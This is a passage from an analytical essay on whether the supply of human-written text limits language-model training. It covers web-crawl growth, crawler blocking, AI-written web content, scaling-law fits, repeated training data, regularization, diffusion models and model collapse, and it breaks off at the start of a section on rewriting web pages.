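The largest of these training sets doubled within five months of Sutskever's talk and then stopped growing. If the largest set had grown 2.4-fold from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, an open model would have used 86 trillion by April 2026. Epoch AI also gives a faster historical rate for language models, 3.7-fold a year, which would have brought the figure to about 300 trillion by December 2026. Epoch's list has one much higher entry, 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. But the smaller model OpenAI released the same day is listed at 23 trillion,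 so the gap probably reflects how Epoch estimated the numbers.

This levelling off is what we would expect if premise 2 were true, but it could have other causes. Developers may have found better uses for their computing power, such as reinforcement learning, or may be choosing their text more carefully. The table also leaves out the strongest models, since companies such as Anthropic publish only a minimum. And the totals include some synthetic data, which was part of Trinity Large's training set. Still, the largest open training sets now have nearly as many tokens as Common Crawl might yield after cleaning. A developer that wants many more has to look beyond that archive, repeat text or generate it.

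### A year of new text against a year of growth

Common Crawl publishes a new crawl each month and counts the addresses it had never visited before. There were 783 million in Common Crawl's *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) and 479 million in Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). Taking 630 million as typical, and using Epoch's figures for page length and quality:

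630 million × 12 months ≈ 7.6 billion new pages a year

7.6 billion × 1,750 tokens per page ≈ 13 trillion tokens

10% to 40% of 13 trillion ≈ 1.3 to 5.3 trillion usable tokens.

A training set of 36 trillion tokens needs another 50 trillion to grow 2.4-fold in a year. The new pages would supply between 3% and 11% of that. Growing 2.4-fold again in the second year would take another 121 trillion tokens, but new pages would arrive at about the same rate.

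The calculation is rough. It overcounts when an address new to Common Crawl belongs to an old page or a copy of one, and it undercounts because Common Crawl misses much of the web. Common Crawl's 75 billion unique addresses are less than a third of Epoch's estimate for Google's index. But even three times the flow would supply at most a third of the 50 trillion tokens. The raw figure of 13 trillion a year is about 2.6% of Epoch's web total, within the 0% to 10% growth that Villalobos and colleagues assumed. They could not narrow that range because old pages disappear as new ones arrive, with between 2% and 16% of links breaking each year.

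Their estimate for the text people uploaded to the internet in 2024 is far larger, at 180 to 500 trillion tokens. That includes text on social media and other platforms that search engines mostly cannot read, so developers can't simply collect it.

Training sets have therefore grown by drawing on the existing stock of text, and new web pages alone could not sustain growth at anything close to the past rate. But there are enough of them to keep a model up to date. The Apple-led experiment on eleven years of web text used 440 billion tokens in its longer runs, less than half of even the low estimate for one year of new web text.

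### Websites that turn crawlers away

A website can ask crawlers, the programs that collect pages, to stay out by listing them in a file called robots.txt. According to *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a more capable system, such requests to AI crawlers were almost unknown in April 2023. A year later they covered more than 5% of the tokens in a group of web datasets, and more than a quarter of the tokens from the most actively maintained sites.

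Popular sites are the most likely to block AI crawlers. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) examined the million most popular websites in August and September 2025 and found that 10.6% of them completely blocked OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, as did 25.2% of the top thousand. Only 4.0% of the million sites blocked Google's search crawler. A dataset that depends on a few big sites can lose a larger share of its data. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) looked at the 50 web domains that contributed most to a collection of captioned images. Its counts imply that sites with about 47% of those images barred GPTBot entirely.

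These blocks apply to future visits, so companies keep the pages they have already copied. The blocks therefore restrict the flow of new data more than the existing stock, and they put new developers at a disadvantage. A robots.txt file is also only a request, and it provides no way to verify a crawler's identity or state a price. A site that objects to commercial training may end up blocking archives and researchers too.

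Some owners want payment for their text, so blocking AI crawlers can be the start of a negotiation. Some news outlets block every major AI crawler except the one run by a company that has licensed their content. The forum site Reddit earned $36 million from data licensing in one quarter, compared with $549 million from advertising, according to the trade publication PPC Land (2026). It sued Anthropic in June 2025 over alleged unauthorised use of its posts. DeepSeek lists both licensed data and public web pages as pretraining sources. Licensing keeps text available, but makes it more expensive and may give each company a different share.

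A developer that wanted to avoid these disputes would have much less text to train on. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) gathered 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text for *The Common Pile v0.1*. At 4 bytes per token, that is about 2 trillion tokens, or one-eighteenth of Qwen3's training set.

### Fewer public questions

Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, has almost stopped receiving new ones. Users posted 207,204 questions in March 2014, its busiest month, and 1,442 in July 2026. The yearly total fell from 1,336,266 in 2022 to 108,981 in 2025, according to figures from the site's database that PPC Land reported. The steepest fall came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but chatbots are not the only cause. The yearly total had already fallen by 39% between 2016 and 2022, and many users had complained that moderators were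 hostile.

In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied which kinds of question disappeared, using more than two million posts from 2020 to 2025. In a sample of questions about the programming language Python, the share of basic questions fell from 33% to 7% within three years of ChatGPT's release, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The easy questions disappeared mainly from common topics, on which models already had plenty of training text. The remaining questions are the ones a model could learn most from, but there are fewer of these too. If the same shares held across the whole site, the number of advanced questions fell from about 200,000 in 2022 to fewer than 60,000 in 2025.

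The loss hardly affects the total supply of text. Stack Overflow has about 24 million questions and 36 million answers. Even at a generous 500 tokens each, that comes to 30 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of Qwen3's training set. But developers lose a record of people solving new problems with new software, which is hard to find elsewhere in public.

*What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) reports that questions on a sister site for the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025. But *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found no fall in requests for information on Reddit and ruled out a drop of more than 3.4%. Some of the missing questions have probably moved into private chats with AI models, where the companies that run the models may be able to collect them.

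### How much of the new text is written by people

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, dating from 2019 to August 2026. They corrected the results using estimates of how often the detectors missed AI text or wrongly flagged human text. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year until January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

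*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found a much lower figure, with significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English pages from July 2026. Both studies used the same archive and had one detector in common, but Pew did not correct its figure for the detector's errors. The share of pages written with AI is therefore uncertain, though both studies found that it was rising.

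The yearly flow of human-written text depends on how much of the text on new pages comes from AI. In Pew Research Center's July sample, more than a third of the pages dated after ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI. Only 10% to 15% of pages have a machine-readable date, so this group may not be typical. However, Pew notes that a separate study of the Internet Archive put the share at 35%. If AI also wrote 35% of the 1.3 to 5.3 trillion usable tokens added each year, people would be adding only about 0.8 to 3.4 trillion.

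That may overstate the loss, because AI text is most common on pages that developers are least likely to want. Visokay and colleagues found it on 27.5% of pages from the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses, but on 11.6% of pages from the few hundred most central ones. In Pew's 2026 samples, the share was about 1% on American university and government sites. Quality filters may already remove many of the affected pages. According to The Decoder, for example, DeepSeek filtered mass-produced pages out of V4's training text.

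### Books, private messages and video

Libraries have text that never reached the web. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Zittrain, 2025) describes a release of 983,004 scanned public-domain books from Harvard's library. They contain 242 billion tokens, or about 246,000 per book. Books are valuable for their long, edited prose, but they add little volume. A training set as large as Qwen3's would take nearly 150 million books of that length.

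Private text is far more abundant. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed platforms such as Facebook and messaging apps such as WhatsApp each hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens, or 1,000 trillion. Using both would raise the raw total to about 3 quadrillion but delay exhaustion by only about a year and a half. Training sets that grow 2.4-fold a year double in less than ten months, so each doubling of the supply delays exhaustion by less than ten months. If growth has slowed as much as the open models suggest, the same text would last far longer. Access is the greater obstacle, because training on private messages would seriously violate users' privacy and rival companies hold different parts of the supply.

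Video is harder to count in tokens. The same researchers treated each second as equivalent to 30 tokens of text and estimated the world's stock at 1,350 trillion tokens, but they acknowledged that most of the useful information may be in the speech. People upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or about a trillion seconds a year. Speech contains at most 4 or 5 tokens per second, so even if someone talked throughout every video, a year of transcripts would contain at most 4 or 5 trillion tokens, which is still similar to the high estimate for usable new web text.

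A company could also pay people to write. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, according to Villalobos and colleagues, but paying them would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. At that cost, hiring writers makes sense only for small amounts of specialised text.

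## What happens when training outgrows the supply of text

A developer that cannot find much more text can still buy more computing power. It can make its models larger, train them on the same text several times, or change the training method so that a model learns more from each page. Premise 1, that rising capability needs ever more fresh data, implies that none of this will work for long. Small experiments show that developers can get several times more out of the same text, but the methods with the largest gains need enormous amounts of computation.

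### A formula for the loss

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. A simple formula, now known as the Chinchilla scaling law after a model they built on its advice, described the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens, none of them repeated. E is the loss that an infinitely large model would still have with unlimited text, since even a perfect model could not always predict a writer's next word. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited text. The constants A, B, a and b come from fitting the formula to the experiments. The larger a and b are, the faster these two terms shrink as N and D grow.

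The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, like Llama 3 70B, the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.084 ≈ 1.86.

The data term falls from 0.084 with 15 trillion tokens to 0.036 with 300 trillion, Epoch AI's estimate of the effective stock. Making the model larger doesn't change this term, so a developer with 15 trillion tokens could never get the loss below 1.69 + 0.084, or about 1.77, however much computing power it had. With 300 trillion tokens, the limit would be about 1.73. Premise 1 is right to the extent that the formula puts a limit on how good pretraining can get if a model reads a fixed supply of text once. But the formula also implies that the remaining gain from text is small, since going from 300 trillion tokens to an infinite supply would lower the loss by only 0.036.

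### How far the answer depends on the fit

Those figures rest on constants that turned out to be wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original results from a chart, using the colour of each point to read the model's loss, and refitted the formula. Hoffmann's fitting software had stopped too early, and Hoffmann's paper had rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which matters when D is in the trillions. The new fit gave E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366.

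| | Published constants | Published constants before rounding | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data term at 15 trillion tokens | 0.084 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| Data term at 300 trillion tokens | 0.036 | 0.031 | 0.011 |
| Floor (E) | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.82 |

Under the refitted constants, twenty times as much text lowers the loss by 0.021, less than half the 0.048 calculated from the published constants. There is still a limit, but a developer with 15 trillion tokens is already much closer to it than under the published constants.

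Neither version is precise enough to locate the ceiling. The standard error on the refitted floor is 0.03, which is larger than the gain from twenty times as much text. Hoffmann's models also trained on at most 500 billion tokens, so applying the formula to 300 trillion means extrapolating to 600 times the largest amount tested. The advice on how to balance model size and text is better supported. Besiroglu and colleagues' fit supports the usual ratio of about 20 tokens per weight, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the original guidance holds up.

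### Larger models on the same text

Suppose a developer has used all 300 trillion tokens and keeps making its models larger. Villalobos and colleagues studied this case with a toy model based on Hoffmann's formula. The data term stays fixed while the size term shrinks towards zero, so the loss falls for a time and then levels off. They estimate that an extremely large model trained on the fixed text would do about as well as one trained with up to a hundred times the original computation and as much fresh text as it could use.

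A number of that size follows from the refitted constants. In a well-balanced model the size and data terms are about equal, so removing the size term roughly halves the avoidable loss. Halving it by increasing both text and weights would take about seven times the text and eight times the weights, or 56 times the computation (about 50 times with the published constants).

Most of that gain comes early. With the refitted constants, a model ten times the balanced size does as well as balanced growth would with 6 times the computation. At a hundred times the balanced size, the equivalent is 19 times the computation. A model a thousand times the balanced size takes a thousand times the computation to train, but does only as well as balanced growth would with 34 times.

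This is the literature's clearest account of a stall, but it assumes the developer never changes its training method. The stall would also come very late. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that a balanced model would need about 5 × 10^28 arithmetic operations just to use the whole stock of text. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, training Llama 3 70B took about 6 × 10^24.

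The toy model's figure of 300 trillion tokens is a little generous because it already allows for repetition, which may work less well for large models than for small ones.

### Training on the same text again

An epoch is one full pass through a training set. Language models used to be trained for only one, partly because some researchers thought repetition was harmful. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models, with up to 8.7 billion weights, to measure how much repetition worsens performance. Their largest model, trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens, had a final loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained for one epoch on 178 billion.

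They summarised the results by working out how much fresh text would be worth as much as the repeated text:

effective tokens = U + 15 × U × (1 − e^(−R/15)).

U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. The constant 15 comes from their experiments.

| Passes over the text | Equivalent amount of fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 times |
| 4 | 3.7 times |
| 16 | 10.5 times |
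| 40 | 14.9 times |
| No limit | 16 times |

Under the formula, repeating data never makes a model worse, but some models did get worse partway through long runs, such as those that made 44 passes over their data. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that scarce text can be stretched by mixing in Python code, which at best helped as much as doubling the number of tokens, even on tests that involved only ordinary language.

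Repeated text is worth less in the newest measurements than in earlier ones. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared every run on repeated text with real runs on fresh text, whereas earlier work had relied on a fitted curve. A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. In models with up to 20 training tokens per weight, the repeated tokens were worth on average half as much as fresh ones after four or five passes. In models with 300 tokens per weight, this took about ten passes. Companies often train well above the balanced ratio, so the ten-pass figure may be closer to their practice.

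The cost of repetition also depends on the size of the model. Chai and Xiong found that the extra loss, in bits per byte of text, was close to

0.02 × z^1.07, where z = (passes − 1) × weights ÷ distinct tokens.

With four passes and five distinct tokens per weight, z is 0.6 and the extra loss is about 0.01. Making the model ten times larger, with the same text and number of passes, raises z to 6 and the extra loss to about 0.14. On one billion distinct tokens, a model with 127 million weights did best after about 15 passes, while a model with two billion weights did best after about four. When the text grew along with the model, the best number of passes hardly changed.

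That is a problem for a company that wants to train ever larger models on a fixed set of text. About a quarter of the models that Chai and Xiong trained on repeated text, among those they could check, ended up worse than after a single pass over the same text. But they trained without weight decay, a technique that reduces the harm from repetition, and they acknowledge that using it could change the numbers.

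### Stronger weight decay and groups of models

Repeating training text does harm when a model overfits, meaning it memorises details that don't help with new text. Techniques that prevent this are called regularization. The most common is weight decay, usually set to 0.1.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could get on a fixed amount of text with unlimited computation. Most of their experiments used 200 million tokens of web text and models with 150 million to 1.4 billion weights. With the usual weight decay, the largest model did worse than a model less than half its size, even with the best number of passes through the text for each. Once they also tuned the weight decay, larger models always did better. The best setting for the two largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual one.

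Kim and colleagues got a further gain from ensembles. An ensemble averages the predictions of several models trained separately on the same text, each with a different random starting point and order of examples. This may help because each model learns different patterns in the text. An ensemble of three models with 300 million weights each did better than the projected limit for a single model of any size.

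| Method, on 200 million tokens | Best achievable loss | Text the standard method would need to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with the best size and number of passes | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
| Tuned weight decay, one infinitely large model | 3.43 | 2.29 times as much |
| Tuned weight decay, infinitely many infinitely large models | 3.17 | 5.17 times as much |

The standard method in this table already repeats the text as many times as is useful, so the multipliers show gains beyond those from repetition. The last two rows are projections, since nobody can train an infinitely large model. Among the models that Kim and colleagues trained, the best single model was worth 2.09 times as much text, and the best ensemble, made up of five models, was worth 3.75 times as much.

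Running an ensemble takes a lot of computation, because every member has to process every question. Kim and colleagues avoided this with distillation, which trains one model to imitate others. They had an ensemble of eight models write text, then trained a single model of 300 million weights on a mixture of that text and the original. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage and took an eighth of the computation to run.

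The improvements carried over to tests of ability. The best ensemble did 9% better on average than the best standard model on three sets of questions, mostly about school science and everyday physics. Kim and colleagues also continued pretraining a three-billion-weight Llama model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models, trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained in the usual way on 73 billion tokens.

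So premise 1 fails in these experiments, because the same text produced more capable models. But this took far more computation. A balanced model for 200 million tokens has about 10 million weights and is trained on the text once. The best single model was 140 times that size and was trained on the text eight times, so it used 1,120 times the computation to get the benefit of about twice the text. With fresh text available, a developer could double both the text and the model size for four times the computation.

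### Models that fill in hidden words

Diffusion language models use even more computation to make up for limited text. In the type these studies used, the training software hides a random share of the tokens in a passage, from almost none to all, and the model predicts the hidden ones from the text on both sides, not just the text before them. To generate text, the model starts with a fully hidden passage and fills it in over several rounds.

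Hiding different tokens on each pass over the text gives the model new predictions to make. An ordinary model makes the same 100 predictions on every pass over a 100-token passage, whereas there are 2^100 ways to choose which of those tokens to hide.

Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 ordinary (autoregressive) models and 100 diffusion models. On 100 million distinct tokens, the best ordinary model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 passes through the data, and the best diffusion model reached a lower loss of 3.55 after 500. For diffusion models, repeated text remained almost as good as fresh text for about 100 passes, compared with about four for ordinary models.

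Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found a similar advantage with more text. They trained a diffusion model and an ordinary model, each with 1.7 billion weights, for about 150 passes over 10 billion tokens, nearly all of it Python code. The diffusion model overtook the ordinary one on programming tests. In smaller runs, a diffusion model did about as well with 500 million distinct tokens as an ordinary model with 1.5 billion. They estimated that diffusion models need at least 100 times as much training computation as ordinary models to reach their best performance.

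Both groups gave the ordinary models the usual weight decay of 0.1, which Kim and colleagues had found far too weak for repeated text. Later comparisons suggest that this weak setting explains most of the gap. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million weights for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. On six tests, the baseline ordinary model averaged 46.8% and the diffusion model 48.1%. An ordinary model with a weight decay of 0.5 averaged 50.0%, and one with dropout, which switches off random units during training, averaged 51.3%.

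Prabhudesai and colleagues had also tried dropout on ordinary models and found that it did not help. But they applied it only to the attention layers, where Gao and colleagues also saw little benefit, so the two results may be compatible. The 51.3% came from dropout in the other main type of layer. Prabhudesai and colleagues did bring an ordinary model's loss close to that of a diffusion model by training it to predict the tokens in 16 different orders.

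Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested the explanation directly, with 100 million tokens and models of 257 million weights. At the usual decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. Strong decay lowered these to 3.48 and 3.42, eliminating the large gap. This does not prove that the ordinary model is better, because the reported loss of a diffusion model is only an upper limit on its true loss.

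They then adapted the useful part of diffusion for ordinary models. Their method, masked-input regularization, has the model predict the next token twice for each passage, once from the clean text and once from a copy with some tokens hidden, and adds the two losses. The finished model works in the normal way. When added to strong weight decay, the method helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text. The benefit grew with model size, with loss falling by 0.006 at 72 million weights and by 0.03 at 1.4 billion.

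A developer could therefore get more from scarce text by regularizing its current kind of model better, without switching to diffusion.

### Why a few hundredths of loss can matter

A small drop in loss can reflect a large gain in ability, because loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy or unimportant. Suppose that one token in a hundred decides whether a step in an argument is right, and that training raises the model's probability of getting that token from 5% to 50%. The average loss falls by log(10)/100, or 0.023. The gains in this field often look similarly small. Twenty times as much text lowers the loss by 0.021 under the refitted formula, and masked inputs lower it by 0.03.

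Small improvements in accuracy have larger effects on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish a 50-step task without error 36% of the time. If its accuracy per step rises to 99%, it will succeed 61% of the time.

When Xu and colleagues compared their 1.4-billion-weight models token by token, masked inputs had changed the average loss by only 0.03, but had lowered the loss by at least 1 on 6.6% of tokens and raised it by at least 1 on another 5.4%. The model with masked inputs did better on six of eight measures. On one set of yes-or-no questions, its score was 55.3%, up from 45.1%, which is less impressive than it looks because guessing would score 50%. Most of the other differences were small.

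Loss and ability can move in opposite directions, so a limit on how far loss can fall doesn't necessarily limit what a model can do. Ni and colleagues trained an ordinary model with one billion weights for 64 passes over 1.5 billion tokens. Its loss on new text eventually rose, the usual sign of overfitting, but its scores on multiple-choice tests kept improving. The model had become overconfident and gave lower probabilities to both right and wrong answers, but the probabilities of the wrong answers fell further.

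### From millions of tokens to trillions

No one has published a frontier-scale test of any method that goes beyond plain repetition. Kim and colleagues used up to 1.6 billion tokens of web text, and Xu and colleagues used up to 400 million. The largest open training sets have more than 30 trillion tokens, about 20,000 times as many as Kim and colleagues used. Plain repetition has better support because Muennighoff and colleagues tested it with tens of billions of distinct tokens, but that is still far less than companies use.

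Kim and colleagues have some reason to expect their gains to last. Their best method kept a more than fivefold advantage at all four amounts of text they tried, from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, and the curves they fitted for the different methods were nearly parallel, though they describe the fits as noisy.

Xu and colleagues give a reason for caution. Hoffmann's formula adds the size term and the data term, so it predicts that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. In their experiments, extra text helped large models more. They proposed a different formula, SoftQ, in which the two are linked:

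L = E + (A/N^r + B/U^(r/(1+a)))^(a/r)

U is again the number of distinct tokens, and r sets how sharply the model goes from having too few weights to having too little text. When both formulas were fitted to runs with up to 300 million tokens and used to predict the losses at 400 million, SoftQ's typical error was 0.006, compared with 0.031 for Hoffmann's form. If the link also holds in much larger models, a shortage of text would hurt the strongest models most.

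The fitted floors also disagree. SoftQ's is about 0.31, while Kim and colleagues' curves level off between 1.89 and 1.96 and the refitted Chinchilla formula gives 1.82. Differences in text and tokens may explain part of this gap, but not much of it, since Kim and Xu both used text from the same web collection. Experiments on a few hundred million tokens can rank training methods but cannot show where pretraining would stop improving.

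Computation may be the harder limit. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that the amount needed for a diffusion model to overtake an ordinary one grows slightly faster than the square of the amount of text. For 300 trillion tokens, their formula gives about 6 × 10^33 operations, roughly 100,000 times what Villalobos and colleagues estimated for a balanced model trained on the whole stock of text. That figure is very uncertain because it is extrapolated from at most 100 million tokens and ignores better regularization. Still, methods that need hundreds or thousands of times more computation suit small collections far better than the whole web. They are already feasible for mathematics and individual programming languages, where good text runs to billions of tokens.

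For general pretraining, the cheaper options are a few passes over the best text, stronger weight decay, and small ensembles distilled into one model. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) lists regularization and ensembling among several competing ways to use spare computation once text runs out, so other methods may turn out to be better.

Even if the full 5.17-fold gain carried over to frontier models, training sets growing 2.4-fold a year, as they did until 2024, would use it up in less than two years. Sustaining that growth would require a steady series of such improvements. Villalobos and colleagues thought this possible because better methods had been cutting the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of about 2.5 a year, but they did not know how much of that came from learning more from the same data.

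## Text written by models as training data

A developer that runs short of human text can have a model write synthetic text as a cheap substitute. If synthetic text can keep frontier capability rising, premise 3 (that nothing else can replace fresh human-made data) is false. But the model that writes it learned from human text, so it isn't obvious that its writing could teach another model anything new. Errors might also pass from one model to the next and build up.

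### The objection from information theory

The mutual information I(A;B) is the average number of bits by which knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. Suppose a library is equally likely to be on any of eight streets, so naming the right one takes 3 bits. A text that narrows the choice to two streets leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so it holds 2 bits of information about the library's location.

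Now let W be the world, X everything that went into a model, and Y the text it writes. If the model's only contact with the world is through X, the data processing inequality applies:

I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W).

A model whose only information about the library was the 2-bit text could write a million pages about it without giving readers a third bit. Some pages would contain the right street by chance, but readers couldn't tell which ones.

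The inequality is a theorem, but it limits how much information a text contains, not how much of that information a learner picks up. Kim and colleagues got more capable models from the same 200 million tokens by changing the training method, so ordinary training must leave a good deal unlearned. Also, X is what went into the model that writes the text, which may be more than the learner has seen. If the writer trained on medical journals and the learner did not, the learner can gain medical knowledge from the writer's text. This helps companies that are behind, but a company that already has the strongest model has no model trained on more data to learn from.

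### What computation can add

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) that the standard theory misleads here because it assumes a learner with unlimited computing power. Such a learner could work out for itself that 8,051 = 83 × 97, so it gains nothing from reading it. Reading the factors does help a learner with limited time, and for very large numbers it could save years of work.

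Their main example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself. The rules and the learning method are short, so in the standard theory AlphaZero's games contain almost no information. Yet the program became better than any human and needed megabytes of weights to store what it had learned.

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that takes the learner's limits into account. Among all programs that run within a time limit, they look for the program P that minimises

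length of P + average of log₂(1/P(X)),

where P(X) is the probability that the program gives to the data X. The second term is the part of the data that still looks random. The length of the best program, in bits, is the data's epiplexity, meaning the structure that a learner with that much time could extract.

Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata to show that computation can create structure. Each is a row of cells that are on or off, and a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. They ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. With rule 15, the models soon predicted perfectly and had little to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress, because the results were effectively random to them. With rule 54, they kept improving throughout training. The three rules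 took the same amount of computation, but only rule 54 produced much that a model could learn.

So a developer can create useful training data by computation, but has to choose the computation well. Finzi and colleagues also caution that high epiplexity does not guarantee better results on any particular task. A developer also cannot learn who won an election by running computations on text written before it.

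### What an outside check can add

The data processing inequality assumes that the model's text depends on the world only through X. A developer breaks that assumption by using a measurement to decide which of the model's answers to keep. Suppose a model gives four equally likely values for the melting point of a new compound, and a laboratory finds out which is right. Keeping only that answer adds log₂(4) = 2 bits of information that the model did not have.

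Proof checkers are different because the axioms determine whether a proof is valid. In the standard theory their verdicts add nothing, but a learner with limited computing power benefits from them, as it does from the factors of 8,051. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) gives STaR as an early example of selection in language models. STaR trains a model on its own solutions, keeping only those that a check has shown to be correct.

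A pass-or-fail check adds at most one bit of information, however long the answer is. In *thoughts on sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel makes the same point about reinforcement learning, where a model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it receives a single reward. Such checks are therefore a good way to improve a model's skills but a poor way to gather large numbers of facts.

### How models can collapse

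Without a check, repeated training on synthetic text can harm models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes model collapse as a process in which each generation of models learns from the previous generation's text and gradually drifts from the original data. Rare material disappears first, and by the late stage the output has little variety and hardly resembles the original.

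A model that can only count is enough to show how this happens. Suppose people write "car" 90% of the time and "motorcar" 10% of the time.

1. The first model learns these shares exactly and writes ten sentences, each using one of the two words.
2. The second model learns the shares from those ten sentences. The chance that none of them contains "motorcar" is 0.9^10, or 35%. In that case the second model gives the word a probability of zero, and no later model can recover it.
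3. If two of the ten happen to contain "motorcar", the second model takes its share to be 20% and writes its own ten sentences on that basis.

After two rounds of writing, the word has disappeared in 51% of cases. In the long run, it disappears in 90% of cases and completely replaces "car" in the other 10%. Every model fit its data correctly, so the loss comes entirely from small samples.

Larger samples protect common words but not rare ones. With 1,000 sentences in each generation, "motorcar" is almost certain to survive the first round, but a phrase that people use once in 1,000 sentences still has a 37% chance of disappearing. If each generation also includes even one new human sentence, a lost word can always reappear.

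Real models have two further sources of error: the network may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the best weights. Shumailov and colleagues tested all three together on OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million weights. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, then gave it each block of 64 tokens from those articles and had it write the next 64. The resulting text, equal in size to the original, became the training data for the next generation.

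When the researchers kept none of the original text, perplexity rose from 20 to 28 over the generations. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss rose by about 0.34. By the ninth generation, the model answered a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original text in each generation, the damage was minor. Even the worst average perplexity was far better than the 115 the model scored before any fine-tuning, so the model still learned much of the task from the generated text.

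### Replacing human text or adding to it

Developers normally keep their human text when they add text written by models. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared adding model-written text to the original data with replacing that data. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million weights, on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new set of stories of the same size, and they trained the next model from random weights. The loss rose with every generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment tested the effect of keeping the starting data, but not whether that data needs to be human-written.

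Accumulation also gives later models more text, which alone might have explained the result. Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested this by discarding the original stories but letting the synthetic set grow just as large. The models still got worse, though more slowly.

They also proved a result for linear regression, where each model fits a line to noisy data produced by the model before. If the first model's error is e, then the error in generation n is

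- n × e when each new dataset replaces the last
- (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × e when the datasets accumulate.

When data accumulates, the newest batch in generation n is only 1/n of the total, so the effect of its noise on the squared error is multiplied by 1/n². The sum of these 1/n² terms never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations there are.

| Generation | Replace the data | Replace it with a growing synthetic set | Add to the data |
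|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| No limit | No limit | No limit | 1.64 |

The figures are multiples of the first model's error. Accumulation keeps the error bounded, but every later model is worse than the first. The proof is therefore a reason to doubt that synthetic text will ruin future models, but it gives no reason to expect that unselected synthetic text will improve them. This bound may not hold everywhere. In an experiment with pictures of faces, accumulation slowed the decline but did not stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared.

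Later researchers have mostly tried to establish how much human data is enough to prevent collapse. In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved that a simple statistical model inevitably collapses when trained only on synthetic data, and estimated the maximum amount of synthetic data that developers can safely mix with real data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) lists adding new real data in each round as another remedy that works. But *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a model trained on accumulated synthetic data can end up worse than one trained only on the real data. Some of the apparent disagreement is about what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count at least four meanings in the literature, and reserve the term for error that grows without limit.

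Developers today can easily avoid the conditions for collapse. Companies keep their old web crawls, people go on writing, and filters remove much of the worst text. The experiments that produced collapse lacked some or all of these safeguards.

### Rewriting web pages

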